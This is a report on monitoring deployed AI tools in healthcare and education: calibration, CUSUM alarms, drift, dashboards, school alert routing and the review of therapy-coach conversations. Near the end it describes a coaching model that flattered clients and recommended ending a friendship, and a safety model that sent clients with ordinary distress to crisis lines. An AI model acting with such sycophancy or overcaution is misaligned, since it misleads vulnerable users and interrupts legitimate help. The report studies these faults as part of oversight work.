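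Override rates are hard to interpret because many alerts get no recorded response. In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians annotated only 1,105 of 3,406 alerts. A dashboard that treated the rest as accepted would make the model look better than the evidence supports. An override also doesn't prove that the model was wrong. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or marked as uncertain five alerts issued in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade.

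Accuracy has several meanings. A common measure for risk models is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients, but a nurse who gets an alert wants to know how likely the alert is to be right. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, describes a model that ranked patients reasonably well by their risk of returning to hospital but was wrong about most of the patients it flagged as high-risk.

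When an event is uncommon, most of a model's flags can be wrong even if it catches most cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will return to hospital, and a model flags 80% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950. It flags 40 patients correctly and 190 incorrectly, so only 17% of its flags are right. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones too.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that outcome data often arrive late or not at all. Even recorded outcomes can mislead. If a nurse acts on a correct warning and the patient stays well, the record shows a warning with no bad outcome, just as it would for a false alarm. A very useful tool could therefore appear less accurate after deployment than before.

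Calibration compares predicted with observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them should have the event. The simplest measure is:

calibration gap = mean predicted probability − observed rate

A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. A small average gap between predicted and actual rates can also hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of both morning and evening patients will miss their appointments, but 10% of morning patients and 30% of evening patients do. If the two groups are the same size, the average gap is zero, even though the model is off by 10 percentage points for each group.

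### The cumulative-sum alarm

Someone watching a dashboard has to decide when a change is large enough to investigate. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a weekly figure passes a fixed limit, but this can miss a small change that persists for months. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − target − slack)

Here x(t) is the figure for period t, the target is its normal value, and the slack is an excess small enough to ignore. S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good weeks doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen threshold.

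Suppose nurses normally override 20% of a tool's alerts. The hospital sets the slack at 2 percentage points and the threshold at 10.

| Week | Override rate | Rate − target − slack | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 26% | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 24% | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 27% | 5 | 14 |

The alarm goes off in week 6. A rule that waited for a single week above 30% would have missed the change.

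This version detects only increases. A sudden fall in overrides can also be a bad sign, since tired staff may have begun to accept every suggestion. The hospital can detect a fall by running a second sum that adds target − x(t) − slack each week. A lower threshold detects problems sooner but produces more false alarms, which take up staff time.

### What the records revealed in Bern

The intensive care unit in Bern uses BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. In the pilot there, Noori and colleagues analysed 223,840 records from 212 patients over 114 days.

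Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the records confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. Patients who later developed organ failure had about the same alarm rate in that hour as those who remained stable, so the early alarms did little to show who was in danger. The team changed the software to withhold alerts from physicians during the first hour.

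This is a good example of records leading to a decision. The rule also withholds any correct warnings in that hour, but the unit's doctors are already watching new patients closely. Anyone who later compares alarm rates needs to know when the rule began.

BEACON had a second problem that could not be seen at the bedside. The model relies partly on blood tests, including lactate, which tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen. Noori and colleagues looked at records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed. The model's mean predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when the test was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign of health, because doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about.

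Patients who went almost a day without a lactate test may also have had better readings on other measures, which could explain some of the fall in their scores. But all of these patients were about to deteriorate, so a score near zero was falsely reassuring whatever the cause. A doctor who trusted it might put off the next test, which could lower the score further.

This effect had seemed minor in earlier testing, but the developers had excluded moments when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when old results matter most. On a dashboard that displayed only average risk, the problem could look like patients improving, because the average would fall. Plotting risk against the age of the latest test makes the fault visible.

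### Did the alerts cause more testing?

BEACON's alarms may also have changed how doctors behaved. Patients had a lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen moments when the same patients had no alarm. Adjusted for the time since the previous test, the rate of testing was 84% higher after an alarm (uncertainty range 29% to 162%).

The patients' condition could explain both the alarms and the tests. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 3:00 p.m., the alarm goes off at 3:05, and a doctor orders a lactate test at 3:10. If she had already seen the pressure fall on the monitor, she would have ordered the test anyway. Comparing alarms with random moments doesn't solve this problem, because a patient is probably healthier at a random moment than when an alarm goes off. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't establish causation.

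The pilot took place within a randomised trial that could provide better evidence. Parts of the unit switch between periods with and without BEACON alerts, and the trial will compare deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure. If the software also recorded silent alarms during the periods without alerts, researchers could compare testing after those alarms with testing after alarms that doctors saw. The pilot's records can't provide this comparison because they cover only patients in the group with alerts.

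### Lower accuracy for women

BEACON ranked women less accurately than men. For circulatory failure, the AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men. The difference by age was larger. For respiratory failure, the AUROC was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or older.

Noori and colleagues also used a cumulative-sum alarm to track the gap between the sexes over consecutive 18-day periods. They set the slack at half a standard deviation of the gap and the threshold at four standard deviations, or 0.225. In early February 2026, the gap for circulatory failure reached 0.311 and the cumulative sum reached 0.231, just over the threshold. The sum then fell, and the researchers concluded that small numbers of patients had probably caused the spike.

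That is likely, because only 64 of the 212 patients were women, an average of about 11 in each of the six periods. The researchers also had to estimate the normal gap and its standard deviation from the first two periods alone. A standard deviation based on two numbers is very rough, so the threshold could easily have been much too low or too high.

Still, a false alarm in February doesn't rule out a difference in how well the model works for men and women over the whole pilot. The hospital would need records from more women to measure that difference precisely. It could combine several periods or wait for a minimum number of patients before calculating each gap.

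### Missed appointments in New York

The Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses a model from Epic, a large supplier of health record software, to predict which patients will miss appointments. When the predicted risk is high, staff may call the patient or book someone else into the same slot. Noori and colleagues analysed 2,914,264 records from 791,319 patients and found that the model's AUROC was only 0.646.

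The model was most poorly calibrated in the evening. It predicted that 31.7% of patients with appointments between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. would miss them, but 58.5% did. At other times of day, it overestimated the share of missed appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points. Staff who relied on these figures might double-book too often in the morning and too rarely in the evening.

An overall calibration figure would almost completely hide the evening problem. Only 2,122 records, or 0.07% of the total, were for evening appointments, so even an error this large would change the overall gap by only about 0.03 percentage points. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening appointments but 5.9% of those at other times, so a failure that seems related to timing may mostly affect one group of patients.

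Severe weather also made the model less accurate. Missed appointments rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average during events such as heat waves, floods and winter storms, from 18.8% on other days. The AUROC fell by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56, which is close to chance. The model used 22 facts about the appointment and the patient's history, and its lower accuracy suggests that patients in severe weather didn't follow the patterns it had learned. The remedy might be to tell schedulers to ignore the predictions on such days, which would be simpler than changing the model.

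### Tetanus alerts in Ho Chi Minh City

The tetanus pilot was much smaller, with 15 patients, 14 of them male. The model used readings from a wearable sensor and issued more alerts as patients got worse, but alerts remained frequent while patients were recovering.

The likely reason is that the training data included few examples of patients getting better. More than 70% of the patients in the final stage of training came from studies that collected no sensor readings after the fifth day in hospital, while recovery can take weeks or months. A dashboard that showed a single alert rate would count useful warnings during decline together with unhelpful ones during recovery.

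The model was also more confident at night, giving a probability of at least 90% in 39.8% of night alerts, compared with 14.6% of daytime ones. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and treatment disturb the signal during the day. With so few patients, one person's long stay could account for much of this difference. The pilot also couldn't show whether the alerts improved care, because they went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients.

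### Detecting changes in the inputs

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care in the next year, so nurses can contact those at higher risk. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. Staff found that Clalit had switched to a new testing kit that March. If they had relied on monitoring the model's accuracy, they might have had to wait up to a year for the outcomes.

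Leaving the shift uncorrected would have had little effect on patients. In a simulation, about 1% of patients had a risk score off by more than one percentage point after 18 months. Enzyme level was one of 48 inputs, and a similar change in a more influential input could have done more harm.

One way to measure such shifts is the Population Stability Index (PSI). The hospital divides an input's values into ranges and compares the share in each range now with the share when the model was new:

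PSI = Σ_i (new share_i − old share_i) × ln(new share_i / old share_i)

If the share of results above a certain level rises from 50% to 70%, the index is 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + (−0.2) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. If the shares haven't changed, it is zero.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes that staff investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model when it exceeds 0.2. It also calls for a review if the AUROC falls by more than 5% or the calibration slope is off by more than 20%. Its alerts have three levels: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate, and red to return to an earlier version of the model. It advises each institution to adjust the limits to its patients and tolerance for risk.

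Such limits are useful for prompting a person to look, but staff can't tell from the index what went wrong, because a new testing kit and a sudden increase in very sick patients could produce the same value. Returning to an earlier version wouldn't have helped Clalit, because that version would have received the same altered results. Converting the new kit's values to the old scale might have been enough.

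### Who acts on a dashboard

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a dashboard called VAMOS to monitor its AI models. According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, it displays measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts, and the hospital can set limits for them. Staff can also examine a single model, such as one that predicts readmissions. Peter Embi, who leads the work, says they could then investigate, correct the model, notify the teams that use it or pause it. He calls the current system "a 1.0 version".

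Healthcare Innovation gives no example of a model that Vanderbilt corrected or paused because of VAMOS. Embi's main example of its benefits is a hypothetical case in which another hospital with more Hispanic patients notices a fault in a shared model and warns Vanderbilt. UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham are among the health systems developing VAMOS further. Vanderbilt University's *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) examines what users need from such a platform rather than whether it makes care safer.

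According to the Digital Medicine Society, accountability is a greater challenge for Vanderbilt than detection. Its article quotes a concern about what happens when "the dashboard's working great, but nobody's doing anything with it". To address this, Vanderbilt sets out who must respond to a problem and how they should look for its cause, which could be a fault in the model or a person using it incorrectly.

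Stanford Health Care assigns this responsibility in advance. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring plans Stanford uses, which specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The plans cover whether the software is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Keyes and colleagues warn that the effort and cost may be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources. A small hospital could start with one measure and one responsible person for each tool, which would be better than many charts that nobody is assigned to review.

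The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were joining. The registry monitors for changes in performance after events such as the arrival of a new scanner. ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a national dashboard that pools data from all sites and vendors and is updated monthly. A hospital whose AI results get worse can use such a registry to check whether other hospitals have the same problem.

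The registry compares each AI result with the findings in the radiologist's report. ACR uses commercial language models to extract these findings and calls them a "surrogate ground truth". This lets the registry process many reports without asking radiologists to label scans again. But if the AI tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed in the brain, the registry counts the case as agreement. The radiologist may also have seen the AI result before writing the report, and Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes that a model's stated certainty strongly influences clinicians. High agreement could therefore mean that the tool is accurate or that radiologists are deferring to it.

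There is still little published evidence that staff act on dashboards. The first-hour rule in Bern and the investigation at Clalit are better evidence than a list of dashboard features, but neither shows whether patients did better afterwards.

### Rare errors and missing people

An average gives a fatal mistake the same weight as a trivial one. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from a tool like Scout contained a dangerous error. Over 80,465 tasks, that would be about eight dangerous answers, while the dashboard would show that 99.99% were safe. A reviewer who checked 500 random answers would have about a 5% chance of finding a dangerous one.

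Finding no errors in a sample is therefore limited evidence of safety. In an earlier trial of Scout, reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found no fabricated content. If those claims were a random sample, the true rate of fabrication could still have been as high as 1.6%.

Some errors also look normal in the data. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task in Scout found that it sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. Yeh and colleagues report that the results looked plausible, and only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Counts of tasks, response times and citations would have looked the same without the error. Duke changed the instructions to forbid dose calculations, first for that task and later for all users. No incorrect summary had reached a patient's chart.

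Once someone has found an error like this, staff can use the logs to look up who may have received faulty output, because Duke records each use of a saved prompt with its response and citations. However, the hospital requires continuing automated checks only for saved prompts that it has approved for general use, and just two of 752 had completed the approval process.

Dashboards based on deaths and hospital admissions also leave out near misses. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, notes that the usual definition of a patient safety event includes anything that could have caused harm, even if it didn't. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it, the error causes no harm, but the hospital should still want to know about it.

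People who never enter the data are even harder to account for. Mount Sinai's records cover people with appointments, so they omit people who gave up trying to book one. If a clinic double-books because of a prediction and both patients arrive, the model's record shows one wrong prediction but not how long the patients waited. Someone who rarely sees a doctor could get a low risk score from a model like Clalit's because they have few test results. If that person dies at home and nobody links the death to the record, the low score may look correct.

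Measures can also improve because people change what they count. Noori and colleagues warn that an organisation could record fewer adverse events by narrowing its logging criteria or changing how staff document events. They recommend deciding on the analysis in advance. Displaying the number of missing outcomes beside each rate would also help, so that readers don't mistake a fall in recorded harm for an improvement when missing data has risen.

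## Logs, reports and alerts for teachers and parents

Hospital dashboards mainly track how well a model performs. The reports that schools and families get from AI tools more often track the child's activity and safety, such as how long a pupil used the tool, what they typed and whether they might be in danger. These reports can help an adult notice a child in trouble, but they are much less useful for checking whether the AI taught the child something false or gave the wrong mark.

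### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, contains England's safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. The department wrote them mainly for suppliers. Under the standards, a product that pupils use directly should record their prompts and its responses, and alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful content or writes something that suggests they may be at risk.

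High-risk alerts should go to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for protecting pupils from harm. The product should require this person's contact details during setup, confirm them before activation and make them easy to update, because an alert could otherwise go to someone who has left the school.

Reports should make sense to non-expert staff and shouldn't create much extra work. Teachers should also get regular figures on how pupils use the product. A weekly entry for one pupil might look like this (the figures are invented):

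| Measure | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time spent with the AI tutor | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Requests for the AI to do the work | 12 of 40 messages |
| Times the AI did the work | 3 of 40 messages |
| Personal information shared | More than usual, mostly about family |

The department calls handing thinking to the AI "cognitive offloading", and it wants teachers to see both how often pupils ask for this and how much of it the product delivers. The number of requests is mainly evidence about the pupil, while the number of times the AI complied is mainly evidence about the product, which should start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. If the AI had done the work all 12 times, the teacher should probably complain to the supplier before speaking to the pupil.

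These figures depend on what the software counts as offloading. The department's examples include clicking a button to reveal the solution, accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills most of the answer, and pasting text into the answer box. Pasting is a weak sign, because the software would count a pupil who drafts an answer in a word processor and pastes it in, but miss one who types out a chatbot's answer from a phone. A high figure is a good reason to ask a pupil how they worked, but it doesn't prove that they cheated.

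Teachers should see the level and nature of a pupil's emotional engagement, but not the content of the messages. In the example, the teacher learns that the pupil has been writing about family more than usual but can't read what the pupil wrote. This protects the pupil's privacy, but the teacher can't tell an argument about bedtime from something serious, or notice if the software has mistaken a short story for a confession.

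The product should notify the safeguarding lead of worrying patterns and repeated disclosures, which closes part of this gap. The messages are still in the log, so the pupil's privacy depends on who can open it. The department expects suppliers to store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding and to restrict access to authorised staff.

The standards are guidance. Under them, a product "must" keep robust activity logs, but most of the details are things that products "should" do or that the department "expects". Meeting the standards "could help" suppliers and schools comply with existing laws, such as those on data protection. A ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* makes them sound more binding, describing them as safeguards that AI developers "must meet". A supplier that ignored the guidance could still sell its product, but a school could reasonably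 refuse to buy it.

The January 2025 version of the Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety expectations* already included activity logging. The 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the changes but suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet the updated standards. What counts as meeting them is also unsettled. The University of Oxford and the department are collecting imagined examples to illustrate what the standards mean in practice, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

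### One alert in Khanmigo

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a US education non-profit. Suppose a 12-year-old girl is using it to practise fractions at 9 p.m. and types that she wants to hurt herself.

Khanmigo's moderation system may flag content such as profanity, threats, bullying, sexual content and references to self-harm. Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* explains that the system combines language models with other tools and some human review. It sometimes flags harmless messages because Khan Academy designed it to put safety first.

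Once the system flags the girl's message, it sends an email and a notification on the site. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* lists who receives them:

| How the child is using Khanmigo | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|
| Through a parent's account | The parent |
| Through a school district, on a Khanmigo assignment | The teacher who set the assignment |
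| Through a school district, outside an assignment | The primary teacher of every class the district has synced, but no co-teachers |
| Through a school district, with a parent connected to the account | The teacher, and an administrator in some serious cases; the parent gets no alert |

If the girl has a school account, the email may go unread until morning while her parents are at home and unaware of the chat. A connected parent could find the flagged chat only by checking her history. If she wasn't working on an assignment, several teachers may get the same email, and each could assume another will deal with it.

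Districts can also have serious alerts sent to administrators, but Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?* says that nobody is on the recipient list by default. If the district hasn't added anyone, only teachers are alerted to the girl's message. The English approach of confirming a named person before activation would prevent this.

An administrator alert is triggered when OpenAI's moderation tool gives a message a high-confidence score. The score reflects how likely the message is to belong to a category, not how serious it is. A crude joke might score high while "there's no point in me coming back on Monday", which should worry an adult far more, scores low.

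Emails to administrators clearly mark serious issues, but alerts to teachers all have the same format. A teacher who has opened a dozen emails about swearing could easily leave the one about self-harm until later. A severity label would be a simple improvement, but teachers would still need to read unlabeled alerts because the tool can miss indirect language.

Besides alerts, parents with a connected account get full chat transcripts, with a red notice under anything the system flagged, according to Khan Academy's *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?* Khan Academy doesn't store images that children upload. The history instead contains a short AI-generated description, and an adult who gets an alert about an image receives a longer one. Because the image isn't stored, nobody can check the description against it or run the image through the moderation system again.

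In August 2025, Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* reported that Khan Academy deletes chats after 365 days, citing its chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo. The deletion policy that Khan Academy publishes is less definite:

- It "may" delete chats that have been inactive for 365 days or more.
- It may keep flagged chats, and chats that users submit as feedback, for up to two years.
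- It may keep chats in research databases for up to two years after the study ends.
- It may keep summaries of chats, a child's inferred interests and documents written with Khanmigo until someone deletes the account.

A parent or school can ask for earlier deletion. Otherwise, a chat that the system flagged by mistake can remain stored longer than an ordinary one. A summary can also remain after the conversation it came from is deleted. If a summary records that a girl struggles with fractions and her parents disagree two years later, they might have no transcript to check it against.

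### How much adults should see

Khanmigo lets parents read every word of their child's chats. Under the English standards, teachers get a summary, and serious concerns go to a safeguarding lead. Parents and child development experts tend to disagree about how much adults should see.

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology about AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as friends or romantic partners. They ran five pilot interviews first. Participants read extracts from conversations that young people aged 13 to 21 had donated from Character.ai, a popular companion service.

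Parents tended to judge a conversation risky as soon as it contained one worrying thing, such as a mention of suicide or flirting. Experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm. Parents also wanted to hear about more topics, including sex, drugs and bullying, and to receive summaries of risky exchanges with advice on how to raise them with the child. Experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis and to combine these alerts with safeguards aimed at the young person.

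The parents have a good argument, since a child may mention suicide only once. A parent may also know something, such as a friend's recent death, that makes an innocent-looking message alarming.

A child who expects a parent to read every line may stop writing about what worries them, or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Yu and colleagues cite research in which excessive surveillance damaged trust and held back teenagers' independence. They also cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star. Unhappy users are more likely to write reviews, so the share of children who object is probably lower.

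This evidence is only indirectly relevant to school tutors. A pupil who uses a chatbot for fractions may not see it as a confidant, and so may lose little if a teacher can read the chat. In addition, the study's interviews were with adults, but teenagers would be the ones deciding whether to keep confiding.

The strongest reason to limit what parents see is that some children are afraid of a parent. If a boy with a home Khanmigo account writes that his father hits him, the alert goes to the parent who set up the account, who could be the father. With a school account, the alert goes to a teacher, but a connected parent can still read the flagged chat. A notification about sex or relationships could also reveal to a parent that a teenager is gay before the teenager is ready to tell them. Sending the most sensitive alerts to a trained person at school first, as in England, seems safer.

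The English standards use both ways of judging risk. A product should react to a single mention of suicide, as parents would, and also look for patterns such as a spike in night-time use or repeated refusals to end a session. The department also points suppliers to the UK data protection regulator's code for children, which says that services should tell children clearly if they are being monitored. Khan Academy's *What safety features does Khanmigo have?* makes a similar commitment to tell every child with access that parents, and where relevant teachers and administrators, can see their chats. Telling children about monitoring may make some of them more guarded, but discovering secret monitoring would give them a much better reason to stop trusting adults.

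### Logging a teacher's edits

Some tools keep records of what the teacher did with the AI's work. One is AICoFe, whose dashboard shows university teachers how much of each model's text they used. The paper *AICoFe* explains that the Autonomous University of Madrid uses the system for feedback on students' oral presentations. Classmates and teachers score each presentation on a rubric and add comments. The software removes names and sends the scores and comments to GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. Each model drafts one paragraph on strengths, one on weaknesses and one with an action plan.

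The teacher then selects, edits or combines sentences from the three drafts. The database stores every model's version, the teacher's own drafts and the model that each sentence came from. *AICoFe Demo* (Becerra, Palma and colleagues, 2026) adds that the log separates the models' sentences from those the teacher modified, so nobody has to guess which sentences came from a model, as researchers had to with the school writing cycles.

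Suppose the three drafts contain 27 sentences, and the teacher sends the student eight of them word for word, changes two and leaves out the other 17. Anyone can see these choices by comparing the drafts with the final text. Over a term, the same comparison could show that a teacher nearly always picks one model, or stops editing when there are many presentations to mark.

The number of changed sentences is a poor measure of how much the changes mattered. Changing "Good job" to "Well done" would add one to the count, and so would changing "You made eye contact throughout" to "You rarely made eye contact", which reverses the feedback. A reviewer should therefore read the edits, or at least a sample of them.

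Unchanged sentences, like recorded approvals, don't show how carefully anyone read them. The log also doesn't show why the teacher omitted the 17 sentences. All three models work from the same scores and comments, so many of their sentences probably repeat each other, and the teacher may have dropped some as duplicates and others as mistakes. If teachers had to choose a reason for each omission, the log would be more informative, but they would have more work and might pick the first option every time.

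The models don't receive the presentation as input. If several classmates mistakenly wrote that a student ran over time, all three drafts could repeat the mistake, and the log would still show that the feedback matched the comments. The best check on such errors is the video that AICoFe stores of each student who agrees to one, which the teacher can watch before sending the feedback. The software also records when evaluators choose each score. A classmate who filled in the whole rubric within a few seconds probably gave it little thought.

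Becerra and colleagues asked students to rate the feedback during the 2024–25 academic year, and all 46 undergraduates and 17 of 19 master's students did. The group averages for coherence and usefulness were between 8.8 and 9.2, presumably out of 10. These ratings are encouraging, but students can find feedback clear and useful even when it is wrong, especially if they have misjudged their own performance. The ratings also don't show what the AI added, because no comparison group received feedback written only by teachers. The team plans to make such comparisons where possible in a larger deployment.

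### Wrong answers that trigger no alert

Suppose Khanmigo tells a pupil that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The correct answer is 5/6, but a safety filter that screens for rudeness, violence, sex or self-harm would not flag the mistake. A parent who knows fractions could catch it in the full transcript, but few parents will check every sum, and a pupil who believes the answer has no reason to complain.

The English standards cover accuracy more lightly than safety. Under them, products should perform consistently as intended, and suppliers should test new versions before release. The monitoring rules apply to products that learners use, and automated marking isn't among the listed uses. The list is explicitly open-ended, so marking tools may still be covered. But a tool that only teachers use could record much less and still seem to follow the guidance.

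To check a mark, a reviewer needs the pupil's work, the marking guide, the score and a record of who or what gave it. A second, independent score is even more useful, because it can expose a mistake that nobody suspected.

### Misscored essays in Massachusetts

Massachusetts used software to score about 750,000 essays in its 2025 state tests, known as MCAS, and about 1,400 got the wrong score. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, attributes these figures to the state's education department. It also says the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. The two figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

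A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell found the problem in mid-July after noticing that some scores didn't match the pupils' essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, read three of the essays. Two of the scores seemed to be off by one or two points. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. The state blamed a "temporary technical issue", and its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored.

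According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, software gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people check 10% of responses. An essay like the one from Lowell therefore had about a 90% chance of keeping its zero without anyone reading it. In grade 10, both software and a person score every essay, so a six-point gap between their scores would be hard to miss.

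The 10% sample should still have included some of the errors. If it was random, people would have checked about 75,000 essays, including roughly 140 with wrong scores. But human scorers and software often differ by a point. If they disagreed on just 5% of essays in a normal year, the sample would contain about 3,750 ordinary disagreements, and an extra 140 might not stand out. A search for very large gaps between the two scores, or for long essays with a score of zero, would be more likely to find a fault like this.

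The teacher could see that something was wrong from the essays, the scores and some knowledge of how the pupils write, without an explanation from the software. Families were in a worse position because they usually don't get full score reports until the fall. In guidance on the early results, Cognia (2025) told districts not to share them outside their organisation and to save potential discrepancies for a reporting period from August 6 to 11. Its examples of discrepancies are mostly administrative errors, such as wrong student numbers, absences and transfers. Massachusetts DESE lists the same dates in a reporting schedule and says that the state won't review discrepancies reported later. A parent who noticed an unfair zero in October would have missed the deadline by weeks.

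The phrase "temporary technical issue" also doesn't make clear whether the fault was in the scoring model or in something around it, such as the software that sends it the essays. A time-stamped audit trail could help identify which part failed, and Cognia could use it to list every essay scored during the fault. Cognia also rechecked the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches, but this check could easily miss isolated errors.

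### Rescoring in Texas

Texas schools can ask the state to rescore written answers. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that requests nearly tripled in a year. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Texas Tribune, reports 2,758 requests for reading exams in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026.

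People did all the rescoring, and in 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Corrections had doubled while requests had tripled, so the share of requests that led to a higher score fell from about 31% to 21%. Schools were probably sending in more doubtful cases, so the growth in requests is better evidence of distrust than of worsening scores.

Two careful people can differ by a point on the same essay, so a higher score after a rescoring request doesn't prove that the first score was a mistake. If schools request rescoring only when a score seems low, some scores will rise through ordinary disagreement, even if the first scorer was as good as the second.

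Because the state recorded whether a computer or a person gave each original score, it could also compare the two. Computers had graded 58% of the answers whose scores went up, and people had graded 42%. People manually review only about a quarter of exam scores. If they also gave about a quarter of the original scores, human-scored answers were overrepresented among the corrections.

That doesn't prove the computer is more accurate, because people may be given the hardest answers to score, and schools may have been more likely to challenge some kinds of scores than others. For a fair comparison, Texas could take a random sample of answers, have both the computer and trained people score them, and ask a separate panel to judge each answer without seeing either score.

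## How people review AI advice after it is given

A random sample of records gives a fair estimate of how often an AI system makes a common mistake, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If a share p of the system's answers is harmful and a reviewer reads n random answers, the chance of finding at least one harmful answer is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of answers is harmful and a reviewer reads a random sample of n, the chance that every answer in the sample is harmless is (1 − p)^n. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a review of 500 has about a 5% chance of including a harmful one. To raise the chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 answers, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful answer. A reviewer who overlooks half of them would need to read about 60,000 answers to have the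 same 95% chance of finding one.

Services therefore direct reviewers towards the records most likely to contain harm. Suppose a chatbot has had 350,000 conversations, 35 of them harmful, and software flags 3,500 as risky, including 21 of the 35. A clinician who reads 500 flagged conversations has about a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. But the other 14 are among the 346,500 that the software didn't flag, and a random 500 of those would have only a 2% chance of including one. The clinician would therefore learn almost nothing about the harm the software misses.

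### Grow Therapy's coaching conversations

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers them an AI coach to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

While a client is chatting, a second language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows the client a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some conversations. They prioritize those with a safety alert, sample low-scoring and unusually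 long ones more heavily, and add a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison.

The scoring model gives each conversation several ratings. In a mock conversation, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach agrees at every turn and suggests ending the friendship. The model rated the coach "Good" for empathy but "Unacceptable" for effectiveness, for keeping to the role of a coach and for avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It rated overall quality "Acceptable", so a reviewer who sorted conversations by that rating alone could have skipped this one.

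Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians read every conversation instead would be less safe as well as impractical. They cite research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a clinician who read 50 a day for 200 days a year would meet about one a year, and could easily miss it. The argument is reasonable, but the company didn't test full review against its method.

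### Two faults the clinicians found

Some clients who described panic-like symptoms were sent to crisis resources they didn't need. The clinicians judged that the safety model was classifying ordinary distress as an emergency, and the company adjusted the model's thresholds. Scult and colleagues report fewer unnecessary interruptions afterwards and no loss in detecting real danger, but give no figures for either.

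The clinicians also noticed that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. This was partly because the model could see so much of the earlier conversation, and it picked up more of the client's view with every turn. The company limited how far back the model could see, and the coach's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

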